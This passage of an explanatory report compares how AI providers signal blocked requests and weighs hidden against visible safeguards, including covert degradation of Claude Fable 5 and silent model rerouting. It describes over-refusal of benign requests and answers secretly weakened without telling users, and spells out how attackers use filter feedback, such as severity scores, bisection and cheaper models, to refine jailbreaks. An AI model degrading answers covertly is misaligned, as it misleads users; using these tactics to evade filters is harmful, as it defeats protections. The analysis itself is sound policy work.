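Attackers can pay less in two ways. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to those of Fable 5, according to Anthropic, and its input costs $4 per million tokens instead of $10. An attacker could develop a disguise on Opus 5.5 and use it on the more expensive model once it worked. An attacker who changes only the last few lines of a long prompt can also have the API store the rest. On Fable 5.1, rereading stored text costs 2.5% of the normal input price. Anthropic bills these refusals like any other request, so the discount presumably applies to them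 too.

### What a wrongly blocked customer pays

Suppose a biologist asks Fable 5.1 to summarise a 20,000-token virology paper, and the summary takes 1,000 tokens. The input should cost 20 cents, and the output, at $50 per million tokens, should cost 5 cents.

If the filter blocks the request before any output, Opus 5 writes the summary instead, at half the price, for 12.5 cents. Before the September change, the biologist would have paid only that. Now the refused attempt adds 20 cents, for a total of 32.5 cents. That is 30% more than Fable 5.1 would have cost, for an answer from a less capable model. Over 100 such papers, the refusals alone cost $20, which is annoying but unlikely to stop anyone's research.

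Because the charge grows with the length of the text, an honest customer who has to send a whole document can pay more per refusal than an attacker, who can often choose a short prompt. The biologist's single refusal costs as much as 20 of the attacker's attempts.

Anthropic gives customers a credit after a fallback towards the cost of storing the earlier part of the conversation again for the new model. Bricken and colleagues explain that this would normally cost 1.25 or 2 times the usual input price, and that the credit reduces it to a tenth of that price. Customers still pay for the refused attempt if it falls into a charged category.

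If an attacker uses a chatbot that another company built on Claude, that company pays for any billed refusals the attacker causes. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced profiles that let such companies identify which customer sent each request, so that Anthropic can restrict that customer instead of the whole company. The profiles could also help a company find out which customers are running up its costs, but the company has to set them up first.

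Legitimate organisations that regularly trigger the filters can apply for verification through one of two Anthropic programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Verified customers get fewer restrictions or access to more capable models. Verification would help the biologist far more than a refund, because it would prevent the block. It also lets Anthropic help trusted users without explaining its refusals to everyone else in more detail.

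### Is charging a substitute for hiding the layer?

Charging for refusals avoids the delays, extra computing and loss of information that come with a uniform refusal. It also addresses a weakness of per-account limits. Campaigns to copy a model's abilities often involve thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic, so each account can easily stay below its limit. Splitting a million attempts among a thousand accounts doesn't reduce the total bill.

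But someone else pays when an attacker uses stolen credentials, and a well-funded group may not care about a few thousand dollars. The rule also leaves out cybersecurity, so someone looking for help with malware can still test the first check for free, subject to rate limits and the risk of a ban. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity, so charging there would penalise many security professionals for ordinary work. Anthropic can charge only where its filters are already fairly accurate, which makes this method least available where honest users and attackers are hardest to tell apart.

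Anthropic's documentation contains no evidence that the charge deters attackers. It doesn't include figures for how many attempts Anthropic saw before and after 24 September, or how many honest customers have paid. Based on the arithmetic above, the charge plausibly discourages some automated searches, but it probably has almost no effect on a careful attacker who reads the response fields.

Anthropic could test this with records it presumably has. If the charge works, suspicious attempts should have fallen after 24 September in the three charged categories compared with cybersecurity, where refusals before any output stayed free. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days before the change and Sonnet 5.5 four days after it, which complicates the comparison because new models bring new traffic and new filters. Blocked requests could also fall because attackers had switched to practising on a substitute,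 so Anthropic would have to check whether successful attacks had become rarer too.

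## How OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon report blocked requests

Claude's API shows developers that a filter blocked a request and usually names the subject area. On Microsoft's Azure platform, developers can also see whether the filter blocked the prompt or the answer, and what severity rating it gave the text. Google and Amazon offer similar detail in some of their interfaces, while OpenAI's cybersecurity checks return little more than an error code. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all send this information to the developer, who decides how much of it end users see. An attacker can also get it by opening a developer account.

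The table compares OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Google's *Safety and content filters* for its cloud platform, Google's *Safety settings* for a newer interface, and AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. It covers only blocks by filters, because a model's own refusal usually comes back as ordinary text.

| Service | How a block appears | Prompt or answer? | Policy category | Severity or score |
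|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity checks | Error "cyber_policy" | Not stated | Yes, always cybersecurity | No |
| Microsoft Azure | An error for a prompt, a finish_reason for an answer | Yes | Usually | Four levels |
| Google Cloud | A blockReason for a prompt, a finishReason for an answer | Yes | For answers | Levels and numbers |
| Google, Interactions API | Error with a reason code | Only for some codes | Broad reason only | No |
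| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | stopReason "guardrail_intervened" | In an optional trace | In the trace | None at the trace's top level |

### A blocked prompt on Azure

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure and adds its own filters. The filters rate each prompt and each answer as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, they block anything rated medium or high. Other classifiers give only a yes or no. One, for example, checks for jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to make the model break its rules.

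A May 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, includes the complete error from a blocked prompt. The developer's program looked up written procedures and sent them to the model with a user's question. One question, in Polish, was about capital ties between borrowers who count as a single credit risk. Azure blocked it, and the program was on its fifth attempt at the time of the log entry.

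| Field in the error | Value | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| status | 400 | The request failed |
| code | content_filter | A filter blocked it, not the model |
| param | prompt | The filter blocked the prompt |
| hate, self_harm, sexual, violence | filtered: false, severity: safe | None of these categories was responsible |
| jailbreak | detected: true, filtered: true | The jailbreak classifier was responsible |

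The accompanying message begins "The response was filtered", which is confusing because the model had not responded yet. The "param" field is more reliable.

### A blocked answer on Azure

If the prompt passes but a filter blocks the answer, the response has status code 200 (success), and its finish_reason field is "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop". The text is usually missing, but if the answer was streamed, the user keeps whatever arrived before the block.

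With annotations, the response contains separate ratings for the prompt and the answer. If a developer saw that the prompt was rated safe in every category and the answer was rated medium for violence, they would know to leave the user's question alone and change what the model writes, perhaps by asking it for a less graphic account.

A developer can also request several answers to the same prompt, and each one has its own finish_reason. If the filter blocks two answers out of three, the prompt itself is acceptable and a retry will probably work. An attacker can use this to estimate how often the output filter blocks answers to a particular prompt.

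Developers also receive the ratings for requests that pass. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* says the ratings are available even for categories and levels that developers have set the filters not to block. Developers can therefore see which of their users' ordinary questions come close to the limit.

If the filters are down or take too long, Azure delivers the answer unchecked and adds an error note. Microsoft advises developers to look for this note so they can discard the answer or check it themselves. An attacker can also use the note to find out when the filters are not running.

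### What developers can fix with the annotations

For the Polish question, the annotations show that the developer didn't need to make the text sound less violent or hateful. The developer could start with the procedures, which may have contained sentences that looked like commands to the model. Microsoft suggests switching the jailbreak classifier from blocking to annotating when it produces false positives. The request then goes through and the program still records the flag, but real jailbreak attempts would also reach the model.

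The annotations don't show which words caused the block, but a developer can search for them. If one of 16 retrieved paragraphs triggers the filter, they can test half of the paragraphs, then half of whichever half contains the trigger, and find the paragraph in four tests. This works because the error shows that the filter blocked the prompt. An attacker can use the same method to find which sentence in a harmful request they need to disguise.

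*Azure OpenAI API* (dw-eastwind, 2026) describes a different kind of false positive, in which Azure blocked a search for a gas detection tube, a workplace safety instrument. Azure rated one category related to physical harm as medium and everything else as safe or not detected. The developer suspected that a chemical term in the product's name had triggered the block. Raising the blocking threshold for that category to high should let such searches through without loosening the other categories. Azure also lets many customers set separate thresholds for prompts and answers, so the developer could leave the check on answers unchanged.

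The category can also show that a block is correct under the filter's own rules. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a thread started by Pierre-Yves (2025), another developer complained that Azure flagged half of their material on wartime Sri Lanka for violence. Microsoft rates graphic descriptions of violence and death as medium severity, which the filters block by default. Rewording summaries of war reports is unlikely to help much, so raising the threshold is the sensible fix. Pierre-Yves's own case looks more like an error. Azure applied the label "Sexual (medium)" to a French instruction to ask users whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you".

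A label may not be enough when the filter settings don't behave as expected. Pierre-Yves had already tried changing them, apparently without success. Cohen (2025), in *Content Filters Not Working in Azure openAI Service*, had turned off all the filters and still got a block for violence at the highest level, possibly because only customers with Microsoft's approval can turn the filters off completely. The label still showed that a filter was responsible, so there was no point in changing the instructions to the model.

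Knowing which layer blocked a request can help even without a category. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) described a public health assistant that could answer "Are vaccines safe?" but not "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" The assistant's instructions told the model to stay factual and not to debate misinformation. A volunteer moderator inferred from the immediate 400 error that a filter had blocked the prompt before the model could read those instructions, so changing them would probably not help. He recommended rewriting such questions in neutral clinical language before sending them to Azure. This is a reasonable fix for a health service, but attackers use roughly the same method to get harmful questions past filters.

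Severity levels can also reveal changes in the filter. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a developer noticed that inputs that used to get a high severity rating now passed with a low one, although the settings had not changed. The developer worried that the filter had become less strict. One example was a Korean question about the latest IT news, so Microsoft may have corrected a false positive. If the filter had reported only whether it blocked an input, the developer would have had a harder time telling a small adjustment from a large one.

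### A filter stop without a cause

Azure doesn't always report which category triggered a block. In *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only*, LaBossiere (2026) describes asking a model what a certain company did. Azure at first attributed its blocks to "Protected material for text", the classifier for copyrighted writing, and LaBossiere set that classifier to annotate only. The next day the blocks continued, but the category field was null, so LaBossiere could only guess which setting to change.

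A volunteer moderator suspected that the block came from a second set of filters that customers can't configure and that leave the field empty when they block something. He suggested checking that the settings applied to the right model, trying a simpler question, removing the system prompt, turning on additional logs and finally contacting support.

In *Azure OpenAI*, Yoshioka (2025) reports almost the same response to the single word "dorayaki", a Japanese pancake. Yoshioka had turned off the filters, but Azure still refused the word in one Japanese spelling while accepting it in another. A moderator working for Microsoft thought the model itself had probably refused. But the status of the response was "incomplete", as in LaBossiere's case, where Azure named a content filter as the reason. A model that declines in its own words normally completes its response, so a filter seems more likely.

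Developers in this position face something close to a uniform refusal, though Microsoft probably didn't design it as a security measure. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reports getting refusals for requests about booking medical appointments and building a job portal, with the filters for violence and self-harm at their most permissive setting. Another user and a moderator proposed turning off the jailbreak classifier, using an older model, creating a new filter and applying for an exemption. Moving to a different Azure data region finally worked. One respondent found it plausible that overloaded servers had returned a generic refusal instead of a capacity error, in which case no safeguard had blocked the requests.

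Forum posts can't show how common such cases are, because developers rarely write about requests that work. None of these threads confirms the cause, either. The threads do show what people try when they don't know which safeguard blocked a request, including loosening several that may have had nothing to do with the problem.

Products that carry out many steps on their own make the cause of a block harder to find. In *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed*, Muru S (2026) used a model that searches internal files and writes a report. Some runs ended with the reason "content_filter", once with a file that contained only company names. Muru S asked whether the prompt, the model's reasoning or the search results had triggered the filter. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter checks all three, as well as the search queries the model writes, and that nobody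 could pinpoint the trigger afterwards. The moderator advised adding a line of description to files that contain only names.

That reply also weakens the case for leaving explanations to support staff, who can look up the cause of a block only if the provider records it. Microsoft doesn't store prompts or answers for content filtering, which is good for privacy but may make it harder to investigate a block later.

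### Google's ratings, and the newer interface without them

Google Cloud's version of the Gemini API gives the most precise feedback of the services compared here. The response contains a blockReason if a filter blocks the prompt, or a finishReason if a filter stops the answer, such as "SAFETY" for harmful content or "SPII" for sensitive personal information. Google also removes the blocked text and adds safety ratings for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each rating has separate scores for the probability that the text is harmful and the severity of the harm.

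In an example from Google's documentation, a developer sets all four filters to their strictest level, tells Gemini to be "as mean as possible", and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The answer gets a harassment probability of 0.716 and a severity of 0.308, both of which Google classes as medium, and the filter blocks it. The other three categories are negligible. The developer can get the list of insults by setting the harassment filter to block only high scores and leaving the other filters unchanged.

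Google describes these scores as rounded to one decimal place, but its examples show many more. The extra digits would help an attacker who rewrites a request many times. A change that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.91 leaves the answer blocked, but the attacker can see that it helped.

The documented reasons for blocking a prompt are much vaguer: prohibited content (usually child sexual abuse material, according to Google), "other" and "unspecified".

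The Interactions API, a newer way of using Gemini, gives less information about blocks. It returns an error with the status code 400 whether the prompt or the answer was blocked. The error code "safety" covers both cases, without naming the category or giving a score. Three other codes ("jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist") mean that a filter blocked the input, but a separate list of error codes from Google describes "prohibited_content" and "blocklist" as blocks of the model's output.

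The sample message for the code "safety" is a request that the developer modify the input and retry. That may be poor advice if the input was harmless and the model wrote something objectionable. With an older interface, which Google still documented in November 2025, the developer could have seen whether the problem was in the input or the output and read the ratings.

Merging the codes hardly hinders an attacker. The model's own refusals still look different from an error, and an error partway through a streamed answer still shows that the prompt got through. Removing the scores probably hinders an attacker more, because they can no longer use them to see that a blocked attempt improved on earlier ones.

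Google still shows some of this detail in AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. A blocked request produces the notice "Content blocked", and hovering over it shows the category and the probability.

### Separate messages for users and developers at Amazon

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sells models from several companies through a product called Bedrock. Developers can attach a "guardrail", a set of filters whose rules they define, to a model. When the guardrail blocks something, the stopReason field is set to "guardrail_intervened".

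To learn more, the developer has to turn on tracing. According to AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment*, the trace can contain the reason for the action, separate assessments of the input and the output, and the text the model wrote. A developer could presumably read a blocked answer there and judge whether the block was justified.

The developer also writes the messages that users see. The settings listed by Pulumi, a company whose software configures cloud services, include one message for blocked inputs and another for blocked outputs. If both messages are the same, users can't tell from the wording which filter acted, though the trace still records it. Different messages, such as "I can't discuss that question" and "I can't show that answer", would be more helpful but would reveal which filter acted.

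*Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, from the business software company Infor, shows an example response with the text "Blocked due to policy violation." Other fields in the response give the category as violence and mark the input, but not the output, as flagged. The token count is zero, which also suggests that the model never started.

An application built on Infor's service should send users only the text. If it sends the whole response to the user's browser but displays only the text, anyone who inspects the network traffic can read the rest, as researchers did with DeepSeek's chatbot.

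The trace goes only to the developer, just as a password reset email goes only to the account's owner. This lets a company hide the details from attackers among its end users, but it doesn't let AWS hide them from a developer who is an attacker.

### Error codes and suspended accounts at OpenAI

OpenAI's own API has marked model refusals separately in at least one case. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced structured outputs, a feature that makes the model answer in a fixed data format. Because a refusal would not fit the format, OpenAI added a "refusal" field, which let programs recognise that the model had declined without interpreting the wording.

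An attacker can sometimes tell which layer blocked a request without a labelled field. McKenzie and colleagues state that an attacker could also infer this for GPT-5. Their tests of OpenAI's delayed check showed that the order of events can reveal the layer even when no message explains what happened.

For models with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI adds automated checks that look for suspicious cybersecurity activity. These apply to GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates as High and Critical risks in this area. Once a customer's traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can suspend access to the model while it reviews the activity, and further requests return the error "cyber_policy". (OpenAI has also moved some requests to a different model instead of blocking them.)

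The error names the policy area but not the safeguard layer, and the developer may not learn which earlier requests raised suspicion. This gives an attacker much less information than a verdict on every attempt. Someone who has sent 200 disguised requests before the suspension doesn't know which disguises failed. A security researcher doing legitimate work also can't tell which requests raised suspicion, and so can't easily avoid a second suspension.

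OpenAI doesn't keep requests from customers with Zero Data Retention, which would make a later review difficult. It may therefore block individual suspicious requests from these customers, as well as suspend their accounts, and both actions return the error "cyber_policy". These customers, including any attackers among them, get feedback sooner than others, but the code doesn't show whether OpenAI blocked a request or suspended the account.

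In a streamed answer, the error may arrive between pieces of text. This doesn't prove that an output filter acted, because a check of the prompt could have run alongside the model and finished after the answer began.

The suspension can affect people who did nothing wrong. If a developer with 5,000 users doesn't identify them individually in its requests, one of them could cause all 5,000 to lose access. OpenAI mentions a period of seven days and lets customers appeal to support to regain access sooner. Developers can attach a "safety_identifier" to each request, a code that stands for one end user. OpenAI can then suspend only that user, after human review and warnings.

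### What an attacker gains by opening an account

Much of the detail that providers give about blocked requests concerns filters that developers can adjust. A homework app for children should block more violence than a tool for crime writers, so the providers leave the threshold partly to the developer. Google turns its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and Amazon Bedrock guardrails exist only if a developer builds them. An attacker working from their own account can loosen these filters or leave them out, so precise feedback about them gives the attacker almost no help.

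This feedback can help an attacker get past the same filter in someone else's application. Suppose a company runs a chatbot on Azure and shows users the same message for every block. An attacker can open their own Azure account, test prompts against Microsoft's filters and read the ratings. They don't know the company's thresholds, but they can reword a prompt until it is rated "safe" in all four categories. Microsoft never blocks text in those categories at that level, whatever the customer's settings. The company's uniform message then hides useful information only about its other safeguards.

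Severity levels also let attackers practice faster. If a new disguise lowers a prompt's severity from high to medium, Azure blocks both versions, but the attacker learns the second is better. Four equally likely levels carry two bits of information instead of one, which would roughly halve the number of queries if the pattern Kaneko and Baldwin found for other kinds of feedback holds here.

Withholding detail protects more when customers can't turn off the safeguard. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms, such as cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, that developers can't turn off. Attackers can't get around these by using their own accounts, so any hint about how close an attempt came helps them. Google gives numerical ratings for the four adjustable categories, but only a label when it blocks prohibited content. If the moderator's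 guess about LaBossiere's case is right, Azure also discloses least about the filters that customers can't change. Anthropic, by contrast, names the subject area for safeguards that most customers can't switch off.

Providers already restrict some of the combinations most useful to an attacker. Google has a setting that turns off automatic blocking and still returns the scores, which would be ideal for practice, but it isn't available to all users. Microsoft requires approval before a customer can turn its filters off, and monitors Azure for misuse. An attacker who tests hundreds of violent prompts there may attract attention before trying them on the target. The ordinary severity ratings don't require approval, so the main obstacle to practising with them is Microsoft's monitoring.

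## Interventions users were not told about at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also used safeguards that gave users an ordinary-looking answer from a different model or from one that Anthropic had deliberately limited. A developer who receives a uniform refusal knows that the request failed, though not which layer blocked it. These safeguards hid the intervention itself, so users had no reason to rephrase a request, report a false positive or look for help elsewhere.

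The companies had mentioned all three safeguards in public documents, but users got no notice when one of them affected their own request.

| Case | Who answers | What the user sees | How the user could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform refusal, for comparison | Nobody | A refusal | The refusal is visible, but not its cause |
| ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025 | A stricter model | An ordinary answer | By asking the chatbot |
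| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The older GPT-5.2 | An ordinary answer, sometimes slower | From the model name in the logs |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5 with reduced abilities | An ordinary answer | Perhaps by testing the answer |

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI described a system that would move some ChatGPT conversations to a different model in moments of "acute distress". According to The Decoder, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said that the system switched models whenever a conversation turned to "sensitive or emotional topics", which covers far more conversations.

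The router chose a model for each message separately. A user could write about a death in the family and get an answer from the stricter model, then ask for a recipe and be back with the model they had chosen. ChatGPT mentioned the switch only if the user asked, which few people would think to do.

A user called Lex tested the router and found that it often sent harmless personal messages, as well as questions about the chatbot's own personality or awareness, to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Users also found what seemed to be a second model, used for prompts that might ask for something illegal. Critics called the system patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

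The security argument for hiding a safeguard hardly applies to people in distress, who aren't trying to get around a filter. A better defence might be that a warning banner could feel like a rejection to someone who has just confided something painful, though this would only justify making the notice discreet. It also doesn't help a user who wanted a particular model and didn't get it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the answers from GPT-5.2

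OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report published the same day, lists "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among the safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), also published that day, said that automated monitors might affect security work, but not that another model might answer.

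The monitoring used a fast classifier to pick out anything related to cybersecurity and a second model to judge how dangerous it was. OpenAI also tracked the risk signals from each account over time. In *Cyber Safety*, a documentation page for Codex, the company wrote that it was checking whole accounts and planned to switch to checking single requests in most cases. A developer could therefore get GPT-5.2 for harmless work because of an earlier request, which makes the cause hard for both honest users and attackers to find.

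A week after the release, a paying user noticed that Codex had become much slower in the afternoon and that its answers felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, the user wrote that they then turned on detailed logging. The log entry for one response listed its status as "completed" and its error as "null" (none), but its model as GPT-5.2. The user later wrote that the switch to GPT-5.2 had come back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

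OpenAI's servers had sent the true model name to the user's computer, but the program hadn't displayed it. DeepSeek's network traffic revealed its filters in much the same way. The missing notice probably harmed honest users more than attackers, because an attacker who expects countermeasures will check the logs, while an honest developer is more likely to assume that the model is performing poorly.

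### Wrongly flagged users and the notices that followed

In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, one commenter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users by mistake and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. The OpenAI announcement the commenter quoted does not mention a bug. Another commenter said that paying for the better model and getting the worse one was stealing. On OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user accused the company of taking the model away from people with "false triggers" and making them verify their identity to get it back.

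OpenAI expected the switch to affect a very small share of traffic, but acknowledged that the monitors could flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Its tests suggest that false positives were a real problem. On a set of difficult examples, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers that the second monitor flagged were high-risk or harmful.

OpenAI chose these examples because they were hard, including borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so the figures don't apply to everyday use. Most everyday requests are much easier to classify, but dangerous ones are also much rarer, so the share of false positives among flagged requests could be higher or lower. OpenAI wrote that it had deliberately accepted wrongly restricting some requests to catch more dangerous ones.

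Notices soon followed. A test version of the Codex command-line program already displayed a message when OpenAI switched a request, and OpenAI promised the same for its other Codex programs within days. A change to the Codex code, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, added a message with the name of the requested model, the name of the model that answered and a reason. The only reason it provided for was "high_risk_cyber_activity". With this message, a user learned both that OpenAI had intervened and in which policy category, which is more than a uniform refusal would normally reveal. (The notices concern Codex. OpenAI applies different safeguards in its API, where a block produces an error.)

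False positives continued despite the notices. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) cites four reports from February to April 2026. One user was rearranging the interface of a video download tool and using cookies from their own browser. Another was taking part in a machine-learning competition. OpenAI staff replied to one report that it would help them tune the classifier. The user almost certainly would not have filed that report without knowing about the flag.

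Vaughan advises developers to state their defensive purpose at the start of a prompt, for example by asking Codex to find weaknesses "so we can fix them before release". This may well help honest users, but attackers can write the same thing.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. When filters detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, the older Opus 4.8 answered and the user saw a notice. For requests about building frontier AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's original passage, which said this safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

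Anthropic gave three examples of how it might limit the model:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user doesn't see.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes, which push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of additional or selected parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone. The service could then use the altered version only for certain requests.

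None of these would change which model answered, so the model name that exposed the switch in Codex would presumably have been no help.

The affected subjects included large-scale preparation of training data and initial training of models, systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%. A company or university group that works on training AI models could therefore have regularly received weakened answers from Fable 5 without being told.

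The original card also offered some reassurance, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the limit on frontier AI development, and wrote that Claude would still respond helpfully. It didn't describe planting errors in anyone's code. Critics called the limit "sabotage", though a user who got a poor answer would have had no way to tell sabotage from the limit Anthropic described.

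### The reversal, day by day

Objections began to spread on social media within hours of the release, and the press was covering them by 10 June. Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for not getting the balance right.

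On 11 June, Willison posted a longer explanation by Anthropic's account for developers. Starting that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) the same day, and the card's list of changes records updates to both the safeguard and its description.

Users lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The directive was separate from the hidden safeguard, but because of it, people could use the visible version for only about a day before the interruption.

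Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using its best models to build competing ones, and called only the hidden part a "serious mistake". Others objected to the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its top model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. A visible notice doesn't address that complaint or give the researcher the stronger model's answer.

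### Why a hidden safeguard could be narrower

Anthropic gave a security reason for its original choice. In the explanation that Willison posted, it wrote that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. It said hidden safeguards can be "targeted more narrowly", which had let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

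A made-up example shows how visible blocks could lead to more false positives. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 100, and the requests Anthropic wants to stop score 80 or more. If users see every block, someone can reword a request until it scores 79 and gets a full answer. To leave a margin, Anthropic might lower the threshold to 60, but the filter would then also catch a student's question about training a small model, which scores 65. If users can't see the blocks, that person wouldn't know to reword the forbidden request, and the threshold can stay at 80.

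An attacker who gets a uniform refusal learns only that the request was blocked. Hiding the block removes even that signal, because the attacker gets an answer every time and has to work out whether it is any good.

Degraded answers are harder to recognise in some subjects than in others. Someone who asks for malware can run the program to see whether it works, but someone who asks how to train a large AI model more efficiently might need an expensive training run to find out that the advice was mediocre. Hidden degradation therefore protects best in subjects where bad answers are hard to recognise, but it also does honest users the most damage in those subjects.

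A determined competitor could still have put the same question to several models and compared the answers, or split a project into smaller questions that didn't mention frontier AI. Anthropic had also published the subjects the safeguard covered and its likely methods in its system card, so AI companies knew to be suspicious. Anthropic kept secret only which answers the safeguard had affected. That is better than hiding the whole policy, and it resembles the distinction Kerckhoffs's principle draws between a public system and a secret key, but it also gave everyone who worked on AI a reason to doubt the answers they got.

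### Did Anthropic say that visible safeguards cause more false positives?

Anthropic explicitly claimed that hidden safeguards can be narrower, but its comparison only implied that visible ones bring more false positives. The spokesperson quoted by Goldman did warn that users "may experience more false positives", but attributed this to Anthropic refining its classifiers to respond to new threats, not to users now being able to see the blocks.

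The revised system card comes closer to supporting the idea that Anthropic had replaced a narrow hidden filter with a broader visible one. Anthropic wrote there that, to release Fable 5 sooner, it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision in the filters that trigger a fallback, and that it would work on precision afterwards. Those filters now included the one for frontier AI development. But Anthropic attributed the broad coverage to the quick release, so a visible filter need not stay broad. With more time, the company might have built one that was both robust and precise.

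The claim about "very few false positives" has a similar gap. Users can't report a hidden safeguard's mistakes because they don't know about them. Anthropic could review a sample of flagged requests itself, but it would have to judge from the text alone whether someone was building a competing frontier model or, say, writing a course on distributed training. In Codex, by contrast, users' reports reached the people who tuned the classifier.

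Even if a hidden safeguard makes fewer mistakes, each mistake may do more harm. If a visible filter wrongly flags ten requests from a research group, the group knows each time that it is reading an answer from Opus 4.8 and can check it, ask another model or complain. If a hidden filter wrongly flags two, the group may spend a week on a weak suggestion and blame its own data. Which filter does less harm in this example depends on how much a wasted week sets the group back.

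### Why critics could no longer trust a weak answer

Language models sometimes give poor answers for no special reason, and users normally try again or add detail. After Anthropic announced that it might deliberately weaken some answers, AI researchers who got a poor answer could not rule out that the safeguard had caused it, even when it hadn't. When fallback is visible, users who see no notice at least know that the filter didn't trigger.

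Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected in his Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best AI model in the world in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". He found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not built one for AI research too. After the reversal, he gave the company credit for acting fast but said the change did not fully restore trust.

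Hidden degradation is a particular problem for people who study AI models. A university group might test how well Fable 5 can design a training system, to judge how soon AI might speed up its own development. If a hidden safeguard weakens the answers, the group will underestimate the model's ability and might then wrongly reassure a government. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests where the visible filters trigger, so safeguards can have a large effect on measurements. Researchers who see the notices can exclude those answers or report them separately.

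The secrecy looked worse because the measures affected AI development, and Anthropic profits when its competitors make slower progress. Anthropic argued that faster AI development elsewhere could produce powerful systems without matching safeguards, and that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify "monopolistic behavior". A section heading in the revised card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". That doesn't prove that competition was the real motive, and a company can have both reasons. But outsiders can't check which requests a hidden safeguard affects, so they have to trust the company's account of its motives.

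Anthropic could have looked for a compromise, such as telling each customer a week later which answers it had limited. Like the delayed reports on refusals discussed earlier, this would have slowed an attacker who tests one rewording after another. A research group could have discarded the affected answers before publishing. Honest users would still have had to work with bad answers for a week before finding out.

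### False positives and circumvention after the change

Judging Anthropic's tradeoff requires knowing what share of flagged requests were harmless and what share of forbidden requests got a full answer, under both the hidden and the visible safeguard. Anthropic's description of the original safeguard gave neither figure, only the estimate of 0.03% of traffic. The revised description drops that estimate without replacing it, so readers can't tell from the two versions of the card whether the filter became broader.

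According to Anthropic's launch announcement, which Lambert quotes, the other filters triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions with Fable 5. Comparing this with the 0.03% figure gives little evidence of how much making a filter visible widens it. The first figure counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, while the second counts traffic. Questions about security and biology are also far more common than questions about building frontier models.

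Anthropic began charging for refusals in the frontier AI category in September 2026, and justified this partly by the low volume of false positives it had measured there. By then the safeguard had been visible for months. If that assessment is right, a visible filter in this area can be reasonably precise after some tuning, which weakens the case for hiding it. But Anthropic gave no numbers, and a "low" volume in September may still be more false positives than "very few" in June.

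Complaints are a poor substitute for these figures. People report a block only if they know about it, so making a safeguard visible will raise the number of complaints even if the filter makes no more mistakes than before. More people will also try to get around a block they can see, so circumvention should be measured by the number of successful attempts.

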